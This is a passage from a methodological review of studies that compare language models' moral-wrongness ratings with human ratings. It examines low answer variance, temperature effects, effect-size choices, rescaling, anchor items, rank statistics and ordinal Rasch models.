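Sorting the scenarios by type of wrong avoids some of this cancelling. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, by Peter Kirgis, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of the short "You see" vignettes on the wrongness scale from 0 to 4. It compared the models' ratings with Americans' 2015 ratings of the same vignettes.

Kirgis gave the models each vignette in a separate conversation, so they rated each act without seeing the others. For some OpenAI and xAI models, he multiplied each of the three most probable answers by its probability and added up the results. For the rest, he averaged ten answers. The first method slightly understates wrongness when the three probabilities add up to less than 1, so it can't explain any extra harshness.

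The models rated harm, unfairness and coercion as worse than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less bad. The harm vignettes include a teenager chuckling at an amputee on the subway. The impurity vignettes include a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, and the disobedience vignettes include a girl who takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The gap was largest for the disloyalty vignettes, which the models judged much less harshly than people did, such as one about an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

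The set also contains acts that only break a social norm, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Most models rated these at about 0, below the human average. Only the Grok and Meta models rated them as severely as people did, or more severely.

Most models judged acts with no obvious victim, such as those in the frozen chicken and rotary phone scenarios, more leniently than Americans did. This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that models are harsh about all minor acts. They may still be strict about minor acts that hurt, cheat or control someone, such as being rude to a waiter.

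The averages for each type of wrong don't settle whether this narrower strictness exists. They mix mild and severe vignettes, so a gap of half a point could come mostly from the cruel acts or mostly from the unkind ones. Scale use could also produce part of the pattern if people rated the disloyalty and disobedience vignettes lower to begin with. A model that pushes all its ratings away from the middle of the 0 to 4 scale would rate wrongs that people put above 2 as worse than people do, and those below 2 as milder. Comparing vignettes that people rated equally wrong, such as a mild cruelty and a mild disloyalty, would distinguish the narrower strictness from this effect of scale use.

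Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models were further from the human averages than smaller ones from the same company. This can be reconciled with the suggestion by Dillion and colleagues that newer models show less bias, because severity about harm and leniency about disloyalty cancel in an overall average, just as good and bad acts do. The models in Kirgis's study are also older, and GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the most recent.

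### Scenarios with a few words changed

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* uses reworded scenarios to test whether models respond to a scenario's meaning or to its familiar wording. The researchers suspected that the scenarios from 2023 resembled text in the models' training data, so they altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change the moral content. For example, a man who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him became a man who cuts it off to shave him, and traps for stray cats became traps for rats.

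People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points between versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell from at least .97 to between .46 and .64. For example, people rated the beard-shaving +0.48, but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.82, close to its −3.90 for the shaming. People rated a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated it +3.81.

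Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes the lift door on an elderly mosquito. When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, the reworded ones averaged 2.70 and the originals 1.45. People also disagreed more about the reworded ones, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 against 1.30.

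The four models in the newer study missed the human averages by 1.08 points more on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. The difference fell to 0.63 after Dillion and colleagues allowed for confusion, and to 0.44, no longer statistically significant, after they also allowed for how much people disagreed. But with thirty pairs of scenarios, the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the original difference. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for disagreement may also remove some of the models' real failures, since people can disagree about a scenario because it is morally hard.

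Their own rewritten scenarios are better evidence that the models seem to follow changes in meaning when the scenario is an ordinary one. People found these scenarios nearly as clear as the originals (1.58 against 1.44), and the models' errors were only 0.08 points larger on them, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, confusion doesn't seem to explain some of the earlier errors. Rat traps are easy to understand, yet GPT-4o-mini rated them −1.59 when people rated them +1.24.

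The original thirty scenarios contain almost no minor wrongs, but people gave seven of the reworded ones averages between −1 and −2, so these allow a comparison that they weren't designed for. GPT-4o-mini rated six of the seven lower than people did, by 1.7 points on average. The exception was the campaign for the prisoners. Most of the six are poor evidence that the model is stricter than people, because it may have missed the changed word. For example, it gave −3.46 to shaking a crying baby doll until its battery died, probably because it treated the doll as a real baby.

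One of the six scenarios, copying a classmate's notes about the final exam, has no such trick. People gave it −1.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.35, so some saw nothing wrong with it and others thought it was cheating. GPT-4o-mini gave it −2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over its ten answers. Strictness would explain a gap of 1.1 points on an ordinary minor wrong, but not why the same model also rated paying off one's debts 1.1 points higher than people did.

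## Asking a model the same question many times

GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of copying a classmate's notes were nearly identical, while people disagreed widely. The same is true of the thirty original scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, where the model's standard deviation was below 0.1 for 19 of them. For closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour it was 0.19, so all ten answers must have been harsher than the average human rating. But the standard deviation of people's ratings was 1.78, so many people probably chose −4, which is harsher than the model's average.

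Whether ten nearly identical answers show that a model holds a firm and strict moral view depends on what the variation between answers measures.

### Older models

Researchers first noticed the pattern in models that are now several generations old. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the surveys from fourteen psychology studies, running each about 1,000 times at temperature 1.0. In six of the fourteen, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a question the planned analysis depended on. In all 1,040 runs of one survey, the model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50. In another, it chose the most conservative option for political orientation in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and "moderate" in the other four. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect because the answers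 are about as uniform as answers to an arithmetic problem.

The uniform answer can be arbitrary, though. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* that the same model identified as liberal when the political options came in reverse order. When they asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all three answered "moderate" every time.

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people's answers, even at the settings that should have produced the most variety. The standard deviation was therefore roughly 7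 to 11 times smaller.

The way the comparison was made may account for some of that ratio. The human figure includes differences between 19 populations. Also, if each value's score is an average over several questions, as is usual for such questionnaires, random differences between runs partly cancel out. Differences between people remain after averaging, because someone who cares a lot about loyalty will rate most of the loyalty questions high.

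Almeida and colleagues ran the widest of these early comparisons, repeating eight moral and legal studies with four models. They collected 100 answers per model, or 200 for one study, at temperatures from 0.85 to 1.2. They raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied at 1. The table gives average standard deviations for six judgments. The scales differ between rows, so compare figures only within a row.

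| Judgment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a chairman whose project harms the environment | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| Praise for a chairman whose project helps the environment | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Whether a deception is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 0.53 | 0.16 (GPT-4), 0.30 (Gemini Pro) |
| Relevance of various moral concerns | 1.23 | 0.74 (Claude 2.1) to 1.59 (Gemini Pro) |
| Fault and punishment once the outcome is known | 1.62 | 0.88 |
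| Whether someone broke a rule | 1.58 | 1.36 |

Low spread between runs is common but not universal. The models varied almost as much as people when deciding whether someone had broken a rule, and GPT-4 varied more than people in a study of valid consent. Gemini Pro's high spread on moral concerns may simply be noise, since its averages correlated with people's at only .57, against .82 to .86 for the other three models, and fewer than half of its replies were usable.

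### Newer models

Almost all of those models have since been replaced, but the newer ones behave similarly. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries to rate how justifiable various acts are from 1 to 10. They had the model answer 30 times in the role of each of the 2,012 people who took the survey in Singapore, at temperature 1.0. Its averages were moderately close to people's, but its answers still varied less.

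Describing a different simulated person in each prompt adds little variation to a model's answers, although it gives them more reason to vary than repeating the same prompt does. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models judge a physician who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Each model answered as 200 invented people per version of the story. Between 45% and 71% of the answers gave the maximum, 6, on all three questions about whether the physician acted out of duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty score was identical for all 200 people when the physician reported to the hospital, and again when he reported to the regulator. An age difference of almost 16 years between the invented people changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points.

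Models also vary less than people on surveys about other subjects. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the median standard deviation among 37 models was 0.55 times the human figure on one questionnaire about work and 0.47 times on the other. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that, across four large datasets, models used fewer of the available answers than people did on 75% to 99% of the questions. On some questions, the models always gave the same answer.

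There is little sign, then, that the problem has disappeared in newer models. In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues treat repeated sampling as the weak baseline against which they test better methods.

### Why the answers barely vary

Abdurahman and colleagues compare running a model repeatedly to asking one participant the same question many times instead of asking many participants. On this view, the standard deviation between runs measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the possible answers and gives no information about how many people would disagree.

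Tuning probably concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then tunes it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models from three families. Each model rated each short description, for example of a job applicant or a worker's wage, 200 times for each order of the rating scale. The tuned models leaned particularly strongly toward socially desirable answers, such as more favourable ratings of marginalised groups. If tuning favours one kind of answer, the other answers lose probability.

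Any extra variety in base models' ratings doesn't make them a better substitute for a crowd, because it could partly come from failures to follow the task. Base models gave far more invalid replies, often producing other text or listing several answers at once.

A model's answers may vary even less when it writes out its reasons first. In a consumer survey, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found less variation when the model reasoned before answering than when it replied directly, seemingly because reasoning committed it to a single justification. Many newer models reason by default, so their moral ratings could show the same effect, though consumer questions are very different from moral ones.

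Even at a fairly high temperature, a model's answers often vary little. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's abilities from sentences containing words such as "only" and "even". At temperature 1.0, it gave the maximum rating on every trial with "only".

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 9, a model gives "7" a probability of .9 and "6" a probability of .1. The average rating is 6.9. The variance is .9 × (0.1)² + .1 × (0.9)², or 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.30.

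Raising the temperature to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The square roots of .9 and .1 are about .95 and .32, a ratio of three to one, so the new split is .75 and .25. The standard deviation rises to 0.43. People's ratings on a nine-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 1.3, three times as large.

No temperature could close the gap in this example, because the standard deviation of two neighbouring ratings can't exceed 0.5, which is what an even split gives. A real model gives the other ratings some tiny probability, and an extreme temperature would eventually make them likely. But it would push all nine ratings toward equal probability, including the absurd ones. The standard deviation would pass 1.3 along the way, but the match would be meaningless because the model's added variation would come from noise, while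 the variation in people's ratings comes from disagreement.

Temperature also changes the average, which in the example falls from 6.9 to 6.75, toward the middle of the scale. So if a model's most likely answer is close to an endpoint, the researcher's choice of temperature partly determines how extreme the average rating is.

### Where people disagree

The lack of variation in a model's answers matters most for acts that people disagree about, which include many minor wrongs. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, such as whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable. To make memorised answers less likely, they had a model rewrite every dilemma and kept only the rewrites that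 no longer resembled posts from the forum.

They then asked ten models for a verdict at temperature 1, once for every human verdict, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. If 60% of people and 90% of runs accept an act, the difference is 0.30. Over all the dilemmas, the average difference was 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The differences were small where nearly everyone agreed. In the most disputed dilemmas, OpenAI's models differed from people by about 0.34, because even the better models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

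Chance explains some of this, but not much. If a second group of 32 people judged an evenly split dilemma, the share choosing each verdict would typically differ from the first group's by about 0.10. A model that always gave the same verdict on such a dilemma would be off by 0.50. The models' errors were closer to 0.50 than to 0.10.

These were yes-or-no verdicts, so a habit of choosing extreme numbers can't explain the missing disagreement. The study doesn't show that models are harsh, because the difference is an absolute value, and a model that is too lenient scores as badly as one that is too strict.

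Russo and colleagues also found a way to restore some variety. Describing each run as a person of a particular age and gender didn't beat the best plain prompts. But giving each run a different set of values, drawn from the reasons people had given on similar topics, reduced the average difference to 0.08, from 0.22 for a panel of several models. The disagreement in those answers came from the human data, not from the sampling.

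Models' moral judgments also differ less between countries than people's do. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in each country's languages, ten times per question at temperature 1, and compared the average answers with the survey results. The model rated fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribe-taking and false benefit claims close to "never justifiable" for almost every country, with very little difference between countries. People in most countries were more permissive on average.

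A model can look stricter than the average person just by giving the most common answer, as with the broken glass in the cereal. This may also be why the model looks strict about fare-dodging, which most people consider a minor wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 1, "never justifiable", and 30 answer 5, for an average of 2.2. A model that answers 1 every time looks 1.2 points stricter than the average person, although it agrees with 70% of people. This can happen for a mild wrong as easily as for a grave one, provided most people choose the endpoint.

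Political violence was an exception. The model was generally more permissive about it than people were, and its answers differed more between countries than people's did. A single rule such as "rate everything lower" doesn't fit both results.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports even less variance in models' ratings relative to people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' variance was between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the World Values Survey. The models were small and old, and on average they rated the acts as acceptable while the surveyed people rated them as unacceptable, so their low variance is weak evidence about current models.

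### What low spread does to an effect size

Low spread also affects how large the gap between a model and people appears. Researchers often report this gap as Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose that people rate an act −2.0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4, and a model rates it −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model is half a point harsher. The effect size depends on which standard deviation the researcher divides by:

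| Divide by | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| People's | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Pooled, with as many runs as people | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Pooled, with 100 people and 1,000 runs | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| The model's | 0.3 | 1.67 |

The pooled figure combines the two variances, weighting each by the size of its group. The third row is twice the second, even though nobody's rating has changed, because the researcher ran the model more often and the model's small variance now gets most of the weight.

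Dividing the gap between the model's and people's average ratings by people's standard deviation is the defensible choice, because the result shows where the model would stand among people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a model 0.36 standard deviations below the average is harsher than about 64% of people. Dividing by the model's own standard deviation shows only how large the gap is compared with the model's random variation, which depends partly on the temperature.

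The standard deviation of people's ratings is also imperfect because careless answers inflate it, as the ratings of shaking a baby suggest. This makes the gap between the model and people look smaller than it is. Reporting the gap in scale points, here half a point, alongside the effect size avoids most of this problem.

Published effect sizes for models can be huge because their answers vary so little. In a well-known finding, people judge a cheap gift from an expensive category as more generous than a pricier gift from a cheap category. The effect was 0.78 in a large replication with people and 9.25 in Park and colleagues' runs of text-davinci-003. If the average ratings differed by the same number of points in both, a spread one-twelfth as large would produce that increase. Almeida and colleagues found effects of up to 5.97 in a study of hindsight where the largest human effect was 0.83,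 and they attribute such increases partly to the reduced variance.

Low variance only partly explains why models' moral judgments look more extreme than people's, because some models also put good and bad conduct further apart on the scale. Wu and Dreher give their results in scale points, which the spread of answers doesn't affect. Reporting the fraud raised people's rating of the physician's character by 1.23 points. It raised the ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 2.2 to 2.6 points. The increase was smaller than people's for DeepSeek-V3 (1.12) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.62).

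### More runs are not more respondents

Running a model 1,000 times gives a very precise average, but that precision is easy to misread. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. In the example above, it is 0.14 for the 100 people, and for the model it is about 0.095 after 10 runs and 0.0095 after 1,000.

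The uncertainty of the gap combines the uncertainty from the people and from the model's runs. It is about 0.17 points with 10 runs and 0.14 with 1,000, and reducing it further would require more people. The extra 990 runs add almost no information about whether the model is harsher than people, though they do give a more precise estimate of how this model answers this exact prompt.

In the smallest of their four studies, Weeber and colleagues had 76,800 answers per model, but these covered only 192 different descriptions. Repeated answers to one description come from the same probability distribution, so the researchers sensibly grouped the answers by description when calculating the uncertainty, just as they grouped the human answers by respondent. Lam and colleagues' 60,360 simulated respondents are likewise 30 copies each of 2,012 people, all generated by one model.

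Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) had models judge stories in several languages and separated variation between repeated answers from variation due to the question. Changing the moral term in the question shifted the judgment by at least 0.5 in 27% of comparisons when the model picked from a list of labels, and in 8% when it answered in a sentence of its own.

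A standard deviation that pools different wordings and questions can confuse readers in another way, because it mixes the variation between them with the variation between repeated answers to the same question. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked 15 models at temperature 0.5 to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good. The models' standard deviations were mostly larger than people's. For statements about causing harm, GPT-4's was 1.75, compared with 1.22 for people.

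But each of these figures pools ten runs, six wordings and four or five different statements. A model that always answers 1 to two statements and 5 to two others has a standard deviation of about 2, even though its answers never change between runs. The human figure is probably the spread between people's average scores, which is a different quantity. To find out whether a model's answers to one question vary as much as people's, researchers have to calculate the standard deviation separately for each question and wording.

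## Rescaled and rank-based comparisons

A model's rating of one act can't show whether the model is stricter than people about that act or just gives more extreme numbers to everything. To tell which, we need to know how it rates other acts, so every test that could distinguish the two compares whole sets of ratings.

### A straight line through the ratings

The simplest test plots each act as a point, with people's average rating on one axis and the model's on the other, and fits a straight line:

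model rating = a + b × human rating

A model that agrees with people and uses the scale as they do has an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1. On the −4 to +4 scale, a shift toward harshness means *a* is below 0, and a stretch means *b* is above 1. On a one-sided wrongness scale, where higher numbers are worse, a shift toward harshness means *a* is above 0. Subtracting the human rating from both sides gives the gap, *a* + (*b* − 1) × human rating. The table shows this gap for a shift of half a point and for a stretch of 1.3.

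| People's rating | Gap from the shift | Gap from the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (neutral) | −0.5 | +0.06 |
| −0.8 (minor wrong) | −0.5 | −0.24 |
| −1.6 (minor wrong) | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| −3.0 (grave wrong) | −0.5 | −0.90 |

Stretching the rating scale moves minor wrongs a little and grave wrongs a lot. If a model is instead strict about minor wrongs, its gap from human ratings is largest for those and disappears for both neutral and grave acts. A straight line fitted to such a model's ratings would miss in a regular way, with minor wrongs below the line and neutral and grave acts above it, so the residuals are worth plotting as well as the line.

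The slope of the fitted line depends on two things:

b = r × (s_M / s_H)

The slope is r × s_M/s_H, where r is the correlation between the two sets of item means and s_M and s_H are their standard deviations. For GPT-5, r is .98 and the earlier estimate of s_M/s_H is about 1.2, so the slope is about 1.18. Stretching people's ratings by that much lowers a rating of −0.8 by 0.14 points and a rating of −3.0 by 0.54. If GPT-5 rated a minor wrong a full point lower than people do, this stretch would not explain it.

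A model's item means can vary more widely than people's and still give a slope below 1, because r is never above 1. The slope also depends on the direction of the fit. Dillion and colleagues had two models estimate the average answers of people in 32 countries to 36 questions about family and gender roles. They report a correlation of .60 and a slope of .49 for GPT-4.1, and a correlation of .50 and a slope of .62 for Llama 3.3 70B. If these slopes were values of b, they would suggest that GPT-4.1 compresses its answers more than Llama does.

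But the published errors are consistent with each other only if the slopes predict people's averages from the model's estimates. In that direction, both models' errors imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of about 0.64, and the two figures should match because the human data were the same. In the other direction, one model's errors imply 0.79 and the other's 0.51. Dividing each correlation by its slope then shows that GPT-4.1's estimates varied about 1.22 times as widely as the human averages, and Llama's about 0.81 times. The models were predicting other people's answers, so these results don't show how either model would itself rate a wrong.

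Chance errors in the human averages also distort the comparison. If researchers sort acts by their human ratings, the acts rated mildest will include some that were rated mild partly by chance, and a model will tend to rate those as worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human graders and the strongest fifth 216 points below, which looks like heavy compression. To check this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two trained graders each, sorted the essays by the first grader's score, and compared the models' scores with the second grader's. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth.

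The same precaution would work for moral ratings, using half of the participants to sort the acts and the other half to measure the gap. The distortion is probably small for large samples. The 0.23-point difference between the halves of Dillion and colleagues' sample implies a typical error of about 0.14 points in the full sample's averages. Within a group of minor wrongs whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, this error would lower the slope by about 8%.

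Graders also use the fitted line to correct scores. Sunkavalli compared the models' scores with human graders' scores on up to 100 essays, then adjusted the models' scores on other essays. The typical error was 191 points before correction, 160 after subtracting each model's average difference (which amounts to removing a), and 154 after removing both a and b. The remaining error was disagreement about which essays were better. This correction is useful for grading, but it makes the averages match whatever the reason for the difference, so correcting moral ratings this way will also remove any real difference in strictness.

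### Ratings that reach the endpoint

The line assumes that ratings can keep falling, but on this scale they stop at −4. Suppose a model has no moral disagreement with people at all and simply multiplies their ratings by 1.5:

| People | 1.5 × people | What the model can answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| −3.0 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| −3.5 | −5.25 | −4.0 |

Fitting a line to the first and last columns gives a slope of 1.03 and *a* = −0.67. The stretch has almost disappeared, and the model seems to rate every wrong about two-thirds of a point lower than people do. A reader given those two numbers would probably call the model strict.

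Including neutral or good acts in the set exposes the mistake. For example, the fitted line predicts −0.67 for an act that people rate 0, but this model would rate it 0. Fitting the line only to acts that people rate milder than about −2 would also recover the factor of 1.5 here, though with fewer acts and more noise. Another option is a censored regression, which treats a rating of −4 as "−4 or worse". Averages just short of −4 need the same care, since an average of −3.8 usually means that most runs gave −4.

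### Standardizing each rater's ratings

Researchers often deal with differences in scale use by standardizing, which means subtracting a rater's mean from each of that rater's ratings and dividing by the rater's standard deviation across acts. If a model's ratings equal a + b × the human ratings, with b above 0, the model and people have the same standardized ratings, so standardizing removes both the shift a and the stretch b.

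Unfortunately, standardizing removes a shift whatever its cause. If a model really did judge everything, even buying bread, to be a point worse, the standardized ratings would still show perfect agreement.

The results also depend on which acts the researcher included. In the invented example below, the model agrees with people about neutral acts and grave wrongs but rates minor wrongs one point lower than people do. The last two columns give the model's standardized rating minus people's, first for a set with one act of each kind and then for a set with eight minor wrongs, one neutral act and one grave wrong.

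| Act | People | Model | Gap with one of each | Gap with eight minor wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.96 |
| Minor wrong | −1 | −2 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Grave wrong | −4 | −4 | +0.12 | +0.59 |

In the second set, the model looks slightly harsher about minor wrongs and much more lenient about everything else, although its ratings are the same as in the first. Minor wrongs now make up most of the set, so they pull the model's mean down toward their own ratings, and the acts on which everyone agrees look unusual. Researchers would be most tempted to standardize in a study of minor wrongs, but such a study would naturally include many of them, which makes standardizing least reliable there.

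### Anchoring on a neutral act and a grave wrong

Instead of using the whole set to define each rater's scale, a researcher can use two anchor items. The question is then how far a minor wrong lies along the way from the neutral act to the grave one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | People | Model | Model with a milder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minor wrong | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
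| Grave wrong | −3.0 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Distance from neutral to minor | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Distance from neutral to grave | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Position of the minor wrong | 31% | 45% | 34% |

The model's scale extends further than people's at both ends, so some of the raw gap of 0.7 points comes from scale use. But the minor wrong is still further along the model's scale, at 45% against 31%. A position of 45% on the human scale corresponds to a rating of about −1.25, so roughly 0.45 of the 0.7 points remain after rescaling. If the model had rated the minor wrong −1.0, its position would be 34%, and most of the gap would disappear.

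If the model would have rated the grave wrong below −3.9 on a longer scale, the measured distance from neutral to grave is too short, and the minor wrong's position is too high. In this example, the position would fall to people's 31% if the grave wrong belonged at −5.9. That is far past the endpoint, but a model that stretches its ratings heavily could get there. A milder upper anchor avoids the endpoint, though people are less likely to agree about it. An open-ended scale such as magnitude estimation avoids the problem altogether.

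A single minor wrong isn't enough either. If each human average has an error of 0.14 points, the 31% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a difference between 31% and 34% can't be distinguished from noise without many more acts.

It seems feasible to find acts that people judge similarly. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) sorted 229 acts into five levels, from −2 for extreme harm or grave criminality to +2 for exceptional virtue, with 0 for everyday behaviour. Three people rated each act, and their median matched the assigned level for 18 of the 20 anchor acts. The scale is too coarse to measure minor wrongs, because all ordinary wrongdoing gets −1, but it would be adequate for choosing a neutral act and a grave one.

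### Comparing the order of the acts

Rank-based comparisons use only the order of the ratings. Spearman's correlation replaces each rating with its rank, from the worst act to the best, and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of acts on which two raters agree about which is worse, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Neither measure changes if the ratings are rescaled in a way that keeps their order, such as by shifting or stretching the whole scale or compressing part of it.

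A high rank correlation is good evidence that a model and people agree about which acts are worse, but a uniform shift in the model's ratings would leave it unchanged. The undetected difference can be large. Sunkavalli's twelve model essay graders ranged, on average, from 30 points more generous than the human graders to 189 points harsher. Their ordinary correlations with the human scores, which a uniform shift also leaves unchanged, all lay between .47 and .56. On the English essays, the models' average scores differed from each other by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of the two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

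Strictness about minor wrongs can also leave the order of acts unchanged. If people rate three acts 0, −1 and −4 and a model rates them 0, −2 and −4, the ranks are identical. Rank statistics only detect strictness that changes the order, for example if a model rates an unkind remark below an act of disloyalty that people consider worse. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that models were harsher than people about some types of wrong and milder about others, which could change the order of acts, though the models roughly reproduced people's ranking of the types.

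Ties make rank statistics harder to interpret. Suppose people rate five acts −0.5, −1, −2, −3 and −3.5, and a model rates them −1, −2, −4, −4 and −4. People and the model order seven of the ten pairs the same way, and the model ties the other three. Kendall's tau is .70 if the ties count as failures. The common version, tau-b, divides the seven agreements by the square root of 10 × 7 and gives .84. Spearman's correlation is .89. These values fall short of 1 only because the model gave three acts the same rating at the endpoint of the scale, so the shortfall shouldn't be read as moral disagreement. Ohio State University reports nine distinct scores among one model's 60 ratings, so many of those ratings must be tied.

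Averaging ratings over runs hides ties without solving the problem they create for rankings. If a model's average ratings for two acts are −3.97 and −3.99, their order may depend only on which runs happened to produce a −3.

There may also be no single order to recover. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether five models made transitive choices when trading one moral value off against another. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. The models' choices often didn't fit any ranking, even after allowing for randomness in the answers. Numerical ratings always produce an order, so a model could produce a ranking when it rates acts one at a time and contradict it when it chooses between them.

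### Hidden severity and cut-points

Averages treat the steps between answers as equal, and ranks ignore the size of the steps. Ordinal models do neither. They assume that each act has a hidden severity on a continuous scale without endpoints, and that a rater has cut-points on that scale that separate one answer from the next. "Extremely wrong" then covers everything beyond the last cut-point, so these models suit ratings that pile up at that end.

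Suppose yelling at the delivery man has a severity of 2.0, and people switch from "somewhat wrong" to "very wrong" at 2.5, so most people answer "somewhat wrong". A model might answer "very wrong" because it places the act at 2.8, which would be strictness, or because it places the act at 2.0 but switches to "very wrong" at 1.7, which would be scale use.

If we add 0.8 to the severity of every act and to every cut-point, each act stays the same distance from each cut-point, so the model predicts the same answers with the same probabilities. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a rater finds everything worse or just uses the severe answers more freely, even with more acts and more runs. To separate the two, we have to hold something fixed, which is the purpose of anchor items.

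Rating data from hate speech research offer the closest worked case. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions. The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, an ordinal model with a separate term for each source of variation:

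log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives answer k instead of the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to endorse, α is the rater's reluctance to give a hateful rating, and τ_k is the cut-point for answer k. (Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", although a rater with a high α is slower to condemn.)

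The researchers fixed θ and δ at the values from the human data and estimated α for each model. The main comparison covered 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. All nine models had a lower α than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. A scale built from the models' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of .916. Rank statistics alone would miss the models' greater readiness to condemn.

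The design can't show that the lower α reflects strictness. Because the comments' hatefulness was fixed at the human values, α would include both any tendency of the models to find the comments worse and any tendency to use the answers more freely.

The question-by-question results are more informative. Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each pairing of model and question, and 30 of the 90 corrections were significant. All nine models were more willing to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general level predicted. They were generally less willing than predicted to agree that a comment was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal, apparently because they took those questions more literally. General harshness would have shifted the answers to every question in the same direction.

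The prompt also accounted for some of the models' readiness to condemn. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most models slower to condemn. The effect was significant for four of them, whose odds of moving up one answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. More capable models also tended to be slower to condemn, with a correlation of .52 between α and a general capability index across 33 models.

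For the gravest questions, on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the cut-points came out in no consistent order, which happens when a rater rarely uses the middle answers. If a model also rarely chose "somewhat wrong", its average for a minor wrong could mix mild and severe answers, so a value near the middle wouldn't necessarily mean that the model found the act moderately wrong.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to questions about computers and mobile devices. In one analysis, it instead held the cut-points at their human values and re-estimated how difficult the questions were for the models. Doing the same with moral ratings would treat every difference in scale use as a difference in how wrong the acts seem, while fixing the acts' severities and re-estimating the cut-points would do the reverse.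 Running both analyses would at least show the range of possible answers.

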